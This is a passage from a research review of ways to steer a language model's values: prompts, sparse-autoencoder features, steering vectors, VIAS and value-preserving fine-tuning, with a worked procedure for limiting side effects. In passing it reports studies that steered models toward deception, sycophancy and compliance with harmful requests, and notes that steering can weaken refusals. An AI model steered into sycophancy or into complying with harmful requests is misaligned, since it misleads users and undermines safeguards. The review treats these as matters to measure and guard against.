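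Part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues point out, was that the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They tried to compensate by using labelled examples to select the feature that best detected each concept, but this did not improve steering. Arad and colleagues later found that a feature can detect something in the text without making the model write it.

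### Better labels and better-tuned strengths

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that SAEs can outperform simple baselines if their features are labelled correctly. They relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. For example, if a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", "baseball" became a candidate label. They removed rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

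With labels from several of the forums, features did about as well as LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and had scored about 0.6 in the original test. Prompts also scored higher with the new labels, probably because the topics were simpler, and they kept their overall lead. Features scored nearly as well as prompts for including the concept, and the remaining gap was mostly in the quality of the text. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

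Their procedure also starts from the features the SAE has, finds topics that match them, and tests steering on those topics. Someone who wants to raise Achievement has to start from that value, and the SAE may have no good feature for it.

Tuning the strength carefully also helps, but steering still scores well below prompting. In the online experiment that put the best strength at about half of a layer's typical activation, the aim was to make Llama 3.1 8B refer to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The best setting for a single feature scored 0.44 on the same kind of scale, while a prompt asking for such references scored 1.67. The steered model mentioned the tower fairly often, but its fluency rating was 0.78, compared with 1.55 for the prompted model. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, was only slightly better than steering one.

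Prompts may have a smaller advantage over features for steering values than for steering concepts. An instruction to mention baseball is very easy to follow, and the judge only has to notice baseball in the answer. A value can shape a recommendation without being mentioned. Han and colleagues found that value prompts tend to make a model name the value, which a judge looking for a concept would score highly. On a values questionnaire, naming the value wouldn't count unless the model also changed its answers. This may be why features were competitive with explicit instructions in Kang and colleagues' test but not on *AXBENCH*.

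### Prompts against steering vectors

Several newer studies compare prompts with steering vectors rather than with SAE features. Both vectors and features add a direction to the residual stream, so they are likely to share some strengths and weaknesses. Vectors did somewhat better than features on *AXBENCH*, so prompts that beat vectors would probably beat features too.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that the answer depends on the target behaviour. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, either adding a vector at layer 15 or starting the prompt with a description such as "You are a pirate". GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the responses showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100.

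Vectors scored slightly higher than prompts for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for undesirable tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). Prompts scored higher for stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates (88.7 against 67.1) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (89.1 against 51.4). Bas and Novak think vectors can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

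Values are more like personality traits than like specific people such as Marie Curie, so this result is encouraging for steering values from inside the model. But steering cut the average relevance of the answers to 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. Bas and Novak tried a wide range of steering strengths and found that quality fell steadily as strength rose, so these averages may include strengths that nobody would use in practice. They did not check whether steering one of the 50 behaviours changed the other 49.

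### Comparing at the same level of coherence

Averages over many steering strengths are hard to interpret because stronger steering increases the trait but makes the text worse. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore adjust the steering strength until the steered text is as coherent as the prompted text, then compare how strongly each shows the trait.

They also tried to build better vectors by copying what prompts do. When they subtracted a model's activations without a steering prompt from its activations with one, the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Their replacement calculates a separate strength for each token:

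$$\lambda = \max(0,\; x \cdot w + b)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at that token, and *w* and *b* are trained to make the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The last two methods in the table use this rule, one at a single layer and the other at every layer. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), at the coherence that prompting reached.

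| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt-mimicking vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Prompt-mimicking vectors, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, the ordinary vector performs much worse, which is the opposite of what Bas and Novak's scores for personality traits suggest. The two studies tested different traits, but their results probably differ mainly because Bas and Novak compared trait scores without holding text quality constant.

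The all-layer version outperformed prompting in every model, by about 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B but by a point or less in the two Llama models. The method also beat the prompt baseline at one layer of each of the two *AXBENCH* models, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 and 1.120 against 1.075, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. So changing a model's activations can work as well as prompting it, given enough training data from successful prompts.

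It is less clear that such vectors would be more precise. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the target trait and the coherence of the text, but not other traits. In a test of sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, their all-layer method produced activations that were closer to the original prompt's, from the tenth layer onwards, than those produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait. A vector that copies a prompt this closely probably copies its side effects too, including any general rise in compliance.

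### Matching a person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh address the question about values more directly, because they score answers on several values at once. Their main measure is the rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values a response expresses, counting only values relevant to the situation. A response that raises the right value but also the wrong ones gets a lower score.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.131 without steering, 0.336 with steering vectors, 0.372 with a prompt naming the relevant values, and 0.478 with both. The prompt also produced better-reasoned advice than the vectors, averaging 3.81 on a 5-point scale compared with 3.46, but the combination averaged only 3.16. The comparison is slightly unequal because the prompt also listed relevant values for the model to play down, while the vectors only steered it towards two values. All the methods did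 worst for people who put self-enhancement values such as power and achievement first.

A smaller test with human readers gives the best direct evidence that a prompt can be precise. Fifty-one people rated how strongly responses expressed various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Compared with responses from the unsteered model, those from the model with the value prompt changed as follows:

| Values | Unsteered | Value prompt | Change |
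|---|---|---|---|
| Named as targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Others relevant to the situation | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant to the situation | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Only the target values rose on average, but side effects could cancel out in the averages. The prompt was supposed to lower some of the other relevant values, and if it did, others in that row must have risen to keep the average unchanged. The target values also rose only slightly, so there was little reason to expect large side effects. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask people to rate the responses steered with vectors alone, so we can't tell from the table which method is more precise.

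### What happens after ten turns?

Steering that is precise in a model's first answer may become less precise as the conversation continues. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tracked values over ten-turn conversations between a steered assistant and a second model playing the user. Each conversation involved one of two conflicts from Schwartz's circle of values, either self-direction against security or universalism against power. The simulated user pushed for either the assistant's target value or the opposite one.

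They measured values inside the assistant, using a probe that estimates from the residual stream how strongly the text expresses each of Schwartz's ten values. The score at each turn *t* is the difference between the two competing values, after putting both on the same scale:

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b}$$

Without steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction and universalism, so the hard test is steering them towards security or power. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when both the assistant's steering and the user pushed towards those values. Drift is the change in the score from the first turn to the last, and a positive number means that the assistant moved back towards the value it originally favoured. Coherence runs from 0 to 100. The adaptive methods add a reminder to the prompt or change the strength of the vector as the conversation goes on.

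| Method | Drift, steered to power | Coherence | Drift, steered to security | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +1.15 | 92.7 | +1.25 | 92.8 |
| Adaptive prompt | +0.18 | 92.9 | +1.04 | 93.1 |
| Steering vector | −0.13 | 84.8 | −0.48 | 28.5 |
| Adaptive steering vector | −0.11 | 93.0 | −0.37 | 74.1 |

The prompted assistant kept writing fluently, but its values drifted back. The vector kept the values shifted, but steering towards security made the assistant repeat itself. Steering the same model towards self-direction left the text almost undamaged, with a coherence of about 90, so testing only that direction would have missed the repetition. Prompting did not always lead to drift. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, values did not drift back under either prompts or vectors when the target was security.

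When the user and the assistant's steering conflicted, the value that the model had favoured from the start prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. This initial preference mattered more than whether the researchers had used a prompt or a vector.

Liscio and colleagues note that a change in the difference between two values could mean that one rose, the other fell, or both. They don't report what happened to the other eight values. Their results therefore cover how long steering lasts and how it affects the text, but not how many values it changes.

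### What would make the comparison fair?

A fair test of precision would compare SAE features and prompts when they move the target equally far and produce equally fluent text, then measure every other value. Kang and colleagues scored all the values but did not match target movement or fluency, while Heyman and Vandeputte matched coherence but scored only the target.

With Kang and colleagues' 17 values, one could start with an explicit instruction to favour Achievement and record how far it raises the score, say by 0.3. The next step would be to adjust a feature's strength until it also raises Achievement by 0.3. If the feature spoils the text before it gets that far, a milder instruction would give a smaller rise that both methods can reach. The side effects of each method are then the average size of the changes in the other 16 values:

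$$D = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{v \neq t} \left|\, s'_v - s_v \,\right|$$

Here *t* is the target, and $s_v$ and $s'_v$ are the scores for value *v* before and after steering. The absolute values stop a rise in one value's score from cancelling a fall in another's. Running the unsteered model twice would show how large *D* gets by chance.

Researchers should also try as many prompts as features for each value, such as 25 of each, and test the best prompt and the best feature on questions they did not use to choose them. The test would need to cover both raising and lowering values, because Kang and colleagues' two models gave opposite results for the two directions. Scoring ordinary advice alongside the questionnaire would show whether the method with the smaller *D* also has fewer side effects in the answers people read.

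## How can side effects be reduced?

If steering Achievement also lowers Empathy, researchers can look for a feature with fewer side effects, build a more specific steering vector, change the examples used to compute the vector, or train the model instead. They have tried all four approaches, though mostly on targets other than values.

### Choosing features that disturb less

An SAE has thousands of features, and steering with each one to measure its side effects takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether statistics that need little compute can identify the features with fewer side effects before anyone steers with them.

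The idea depends on how a change to the residual stream spreads through the model. Let $u_j$ be the activation of feature *j* in a later layer. If the steering is weak, $u_j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, (g_j \cdot d_f)$$

where α is the steering strength, $d_f$ is the direction of the steered feature, and $g_j$ is the gradient, the direction in which $u_j$ rises fastest. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The later feature stays still if the two directions are at right angles, and changes more the closer they are to lining up.

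Suppose the stream has two numbers, and three later features have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Steering along (1, 0) with a strength of 0.1 changes the features by 0.1, 0 and 0.06. Steering along (0.6, 0.8) with the same strength changes all three, by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. Some overlap is unavoidable because an SAE has far more directions than the stream has numbers. But steering along a direction that is close to many others should disturb more features than steering along one that is close to few.

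Duan measured two properties of each feature. *Stability* is how consistently the feature affects the model's predictions:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta \ell_i,\; \overline{\Delta \ell}\right)\right|$$

Here $\Delta \ell_i$ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens in passage *i*, and $\overline{\Delta \ell}$ is the average change over *n* passages. A feature scores 1 if its effect always lies along the same line. Because of the absolute value, a feature can score well even if its effects point in opposite directions in different passages, which would be a serious fault in a feature meant to raise a value.

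*Collateral spread* is the average number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in next-token scores. Without this division, a feature could seem to have few side effects just because its overall effect is weak.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, some of which activated the feature strongly and some hardly at all. A regression then predicted the results from statistics computed beforehand, such as how crowded the feature's neighbourhood was, which other features tended to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affected next-token scores. For features not used to fit the regression, the predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features had a rank correlation of 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other models. Predictions based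 on how often a feature was active had correlations between −0.05 and 0.14.

Duan tested whether the predictions help in choosing a feature by ranking unseen features from cleanest to messiest, then steering on new passages with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking. Higher stability and lower collateral spread are better.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy |
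|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |

Stability and collateral spread both improved in GPT-2-small. Only stability improved in Pythia-70M, and only collateral spread improved in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was about a quarter lower. In Gemma-2-2B, collateral spread was 4% lower and stability did not improve. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

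Comparing the features predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be worst overstates how useful the method is, because someone without the predictions would choose more or less at random, not pick the worst feature. In Gemma, randomly chosen features had a collateral spread of 0.434, practically the same as the predicted-clean ones. In GPT-2, their spread was 3.83, compared with 3.49 for the predicted-clean ones, and the difference could be chance. The predictions may therefore be better at ruling out bad features than at finding unusually good ones.

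Low stability in the two larger models is also a concern, because a feature's effect in one passage was a poor guide to its effect in the next, even for features predicted to be clean.

Duan steered very weakly, which suits the formula but not most practical uses. In Gemma-2-2B, the added vector was about one unit long, a tiny fraction of the residual stream's length. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread faded when Duan doubled the strength. In Llama, the advantage shrank with an SAE four times as large, to 0.248 against 0.293, a difference that could be due to chance.

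Finally, collateral spread measures disturbance to other SAE features, not to values. Most of the disturbed features may be unrelated to values, but disturbing a single one could be enough to lower Empathy. A reasonable next test would be to steer Kang and colleagues' models with the features that have the highest and lowest collateral spread, and count how many of the 17 values change.

### Designing a cleaner vector

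One can search for a direction that has the desired effect instead of using a feature's own direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) shows why a feature's own direction may not have that effect. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a feature that is active on the names of months made the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", so a year is likely to come next.

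Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, uses the SAE to measure what steering does. The model writes text while steered with some vector, then reads that text back without steering, and the SAE records the average activation of every feature. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives the vector's effects. Chalnev and colleagues did this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear prediction:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

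Here *x* is a steering vector, $\hat{y}$ lists its predicted effects on all 16,384 features, and *M* has one column per feature. The vector for raising feature *j* is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The first term is the direction predicted to raise feature *j* the most for a given length. The second term counters *b*, the part of the predicted effects that is the same for every vector.

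The aim is to move one feature and few others. The penalty for moving the others comes from the data rather than a separate term in the formula, because Chalnev and colleagues set each vector's strength so that it worsened the model's next-token predictions by the same fixed amount. Suppose two vectors both raise the target feature by 1 per unit of strength, but one reaches that limit at a strength of 10 and the other, which disturbs more of the model, reaches it at 4. Their measured effects on the target feature are then 10 and 4, so the fit favours the less disruptive vector. Solving directly for a vector with the desired effects on all features at once worked much worse, with an average score of 0.12 instead of 0.36.

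Tests of the method covered nine topics, including weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text covered the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages at the best steering strength for each topic.

| Model | Targeted vector | Ordinary steering vector | SAE feature's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
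| Gemma-2-2B | 0.360 | 0.217 | 0.129 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.338 | 0.253 | 0.218 |

In the larger model, ordinary vectors still beat the targeted ones on four of the nine topics. Like *AXBENCH*, the test didn't measure side effects beyond text quality. At very high strength, for example, the London vector made the model write almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

Values would be harder to target than topics because the method can only target features the SAE already has. One could instead fit the same kind of predictor to the 17 value orientations, but that would require giving the model the questionnaire while steering it with each of thousands of different vectors.

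Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, put the penalty into the objective itself. Let *h* be the residual stream and *x* the steered stream, both scaled to length 1, and let *d* be the target direction. They look for the *x* that minimises

$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad d \cdot x = \alpha,\;\; \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

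The first condition sets how closely the steered stream must align with the target. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it from the model's activations on ordinary text, so directions that the model uses heavily carry a larger penalty. Plain vector addition treats all directions alike. At the same rate of successful steering, their method kept accuracy on other tasks up to 20% higher than plain addition did. Steering counted as successful when the model complied with harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to steering values.

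Σ can also give extra weight to chosen directions, so a developer raising Achievement could heavily penalize changes in Empathy. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) protect safety in a related way. They learn which component of a finished steering vector weakens refusals and remove it. The edited vector kept most of its intended effect.

### Isolating one value from the others

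Protecting Empathy in this way requires a direction that represents Empathy specifically, not values in general. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in *VIAS* that a common way of building value vectors doesn't produce such a direction. They used 21 values that an organisation might want its chatbot to follow, including Innovation, Integrity and Reliability, and workplace scenarios that each involve several of these values.

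They first contrasted answers that upheld all of a scenario's values with answers that violated all of them. Because each pair of answers differed in every relevant value at once, the resulting vectors mostly captured compliance in general, much like the common direction that Han and colleagues found under value prompts. The vectors for different values were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. Steering towards Innovation is therefore nearly the same as steering towards Reliability, and giving the vectors different weights can't separate them.

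Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) changes one value at a time. Take a scenario that involves Innovation, Integrity and Reliability. One prompt asks the model to uphold all three, and the other leaves out Innovation but is otherwise the same. Mittal and colleagues keep the two answers only if a judging model finds that the first upholds Innovation, the second doesn't, and each upholds at least half of the remaining values. The vector for value *V* is the average difference in activations over the scenarios that remain:

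$$d_V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(a_{\text{all}}(s) - a_{\text{without }V}(s)\right)$$

Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, between 384 and 803 passed. For Qwen2.5-7B, that left an average of 18 pairs per value.

In the table, overlap is the average cosine similarity between the 21 vectors, ignoring sign. Full compliance is the share of 800 new scenarios in which the answer upheld every relevant value.

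| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all values contrasted at once | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Overlap, VIAS | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Full compliance, no value prompt or steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Full compliance, VIAS alone | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Full compliance, prompt alone | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Full compliance, prompt and VIAS | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

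Combining the prompt with VIAS gave better results than the prompt alone in all three models, but only the gain in Phi is clearly larger than chance would explain. The figures are the highest from tests at a range of steering strengths, so they are probably slightly inflated. A second judging model gave much lower scores overall but ranked the methods in the same order.

These compliance figures don't show whether the method can steer one value at a time, because they come from a vector that averages the pairs for all 21 values. Mittal and colleagues also tried combining only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario, without the value prompt. Compared with the same weighting across all values, this helped in Mistral but not in the other two models.

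Using the prompt and VIAS together also had side effects. Most values improved, especially those that had started low, such as Innovation, but compliance with Reliability fell in Mistral and Phi.

In a separate test, Mittal and colleagues steered the models towards one value at a time, using 16 scenarios per value and no value prompt. They divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the changes in the other values. The ratio was 0.45 in Phi, so compliance with the target rose on average by a little less than half as much as compliance with the other values changed. It was −0.14 in Mistral and −0.53 in Qwen, which means that steering towards a value lowered compliance with it on average in both models.

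The ratio is a harsh measure, since random changes always add to the average size of the other changes but can cancel out in the target. Even so, a precise method should score well above 1, and none of the three models came close. Making the vectors nearly perpendicular didn't give independent control over the values, which fits Ong and colleagues' finding that similarity between vectors poorly predicts side effects. Mittal and colleagues note that leaving one value out of a prompt may also change how the model follows the others, so a vector may still contain more than its own value.

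### Holding the other values in place by training

Training can change one value while explicitly teaching the model to keep the others. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had a model rate 594 statements from 1 to 6, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. To lower Achievement, for example, they changed the ratings of the Achievement statements to 1 and kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values. They then trained a small add-on to the model on all the ratings, so most of the training examples taught it to answer as before.

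The table shows the results on new statements, averaged over ten add-ons per model, one for each value. It also shows accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K before and after training.

| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the target value | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
| Average change in the other values | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| MMLU | 68.1% → 65.9% | 68.4% → 67.1% | 73.0% → 71.6% |
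| GSM8K | 80.4% → 80.3% | 77.8% → 75.8% | 88.6% → 87.2% |

The target value moved 4 to 14 times as far as the other values did. This separation is much better than what VIAS achieved, but the test was easier because the new statements had the same format as the training examples. Results also varied by value. Lowering Security in Llama moved the other values by 0.89 on average, and the add-on for Hedonism in Falcon didn't lower Hedonism at all.

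Accuracy drops slightly, and each value needs its own add-on, which takes about three hours to train on one A100, an AI processor.

The effect partly carried over to moral judgements. Nie and colleagues asked the models who was in the wrong in personal conflicts described on Reddit. Lowering a value shifted the models' verdicts in the expected direction by a weighted average of 5 percentage points in Falcon, 11 in Llama and 19 in Qwen. Steering vectors built from the same statements shifted the verdicts by about 1 point at most. Raising values worked less well than lowering them, probably because most ratings were already high.

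Conformity was an exception. Its ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Many of the conformity statements described following rules or showing restraint. After Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. A change that looks successful on a questionnaire can therefore fail on other tasks because of how the statements are worded.

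They tested each add-on on conflicts involving its own target value, so the Reddit results don't show whether the add-ons had side effects on other values outside the questionnaire.

Training without this kind of protection may not help much. Mittal and colleagues also trained add-ons on answers that upheld every relevant value, but only Phi clearly improved over its untrained version under the same conditions, by 3 percentage points.

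### A worked procedure for one value

Suppose a developer wants to raise a study assistant's Achievement score by 0.3 without lowering its Empathy score by more than 0.1. Based on the available methods, the developer could take the following steps.

1. Score the unsteered model twice on every value to measure the noise, and keep half of the questions for the final check. Kang and colleagues also kept questions aside, but did not measure the noise.
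2. Collect candidates, such as 25 differently worded instructions to favour Achievement and 25 features that are more active on text expressing Achievement than on neutral text. Experiments have shown that both instructions and features can shift values.
3. Drop the features that are unlikely to work. Arad and colleagues' output score can remove those that only detect something in the text, and Duan's statistics can remove those likely to disturb many others. Neither filter has a test on values behind it.
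4. Choose which values to check first, for instance with Ong and colleagues' forecasts or a value causal graph. Both predict side effects too poorly to replace measuring them.
5. Adjust each candidate's wording or steering strength until Achievement rises by 0.3, without leaving the safe range of strengths. Researchers have measured safe ranges for some models, but Kang and colleagues did not match their methods in this way.
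6. Compare the changes in all the other values, looking at Empathy separately as well as at the average.
7. If no candidate stays within the limits, combine or replace methods. An instruction could also ask the model to keep favouring Empathy, or the developer could add a vector built from VIAS pairs. If that fails, an add-on trained to hold the other values in place is the option with the best evidence, though the evidence comes from a questionnaire and mostly from lowering values.
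8. Run the final check on the questions kept aside, and on ordinary advice, knowledge, refusals with and without jailbreaks, and long conversations. Each of these checks has revealed side effects in some experiment, but in different models and with different targets.

With invented figures, the comparison in step 6 might look like this:

| Candidate | Change in Achievement | Average change in the other 16 values | Change in Empathy |
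|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, second run | +0.02 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Instruction A | +0.31 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Instruction B | +0.29 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Feature A | +0.30 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Feature B, at the highest usable strength | +0.12 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Instruction B has the smallest average side effect of the candidates that reach the target, but it lowers Empathy too much. Feature B seems to have small side effects mainly because it has so little effect overall. The developer would choose Feature A, whose average side effect of 0.10 is not far above the 0.06 measured without steering.

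In the final check, Achievement might then rise by only 0.22 and Empathy fall by 0.09. Some shortfall in Achievement is likely, because luck usually contributes to the best result among 50 candidates. Empathy would still be within the limit, so the developer could accept the smaller rise in Achievement. Increasing the strength to recover the missing 0.08 could push Empathy past the limit, and the developer would need new questions to check the new setting.
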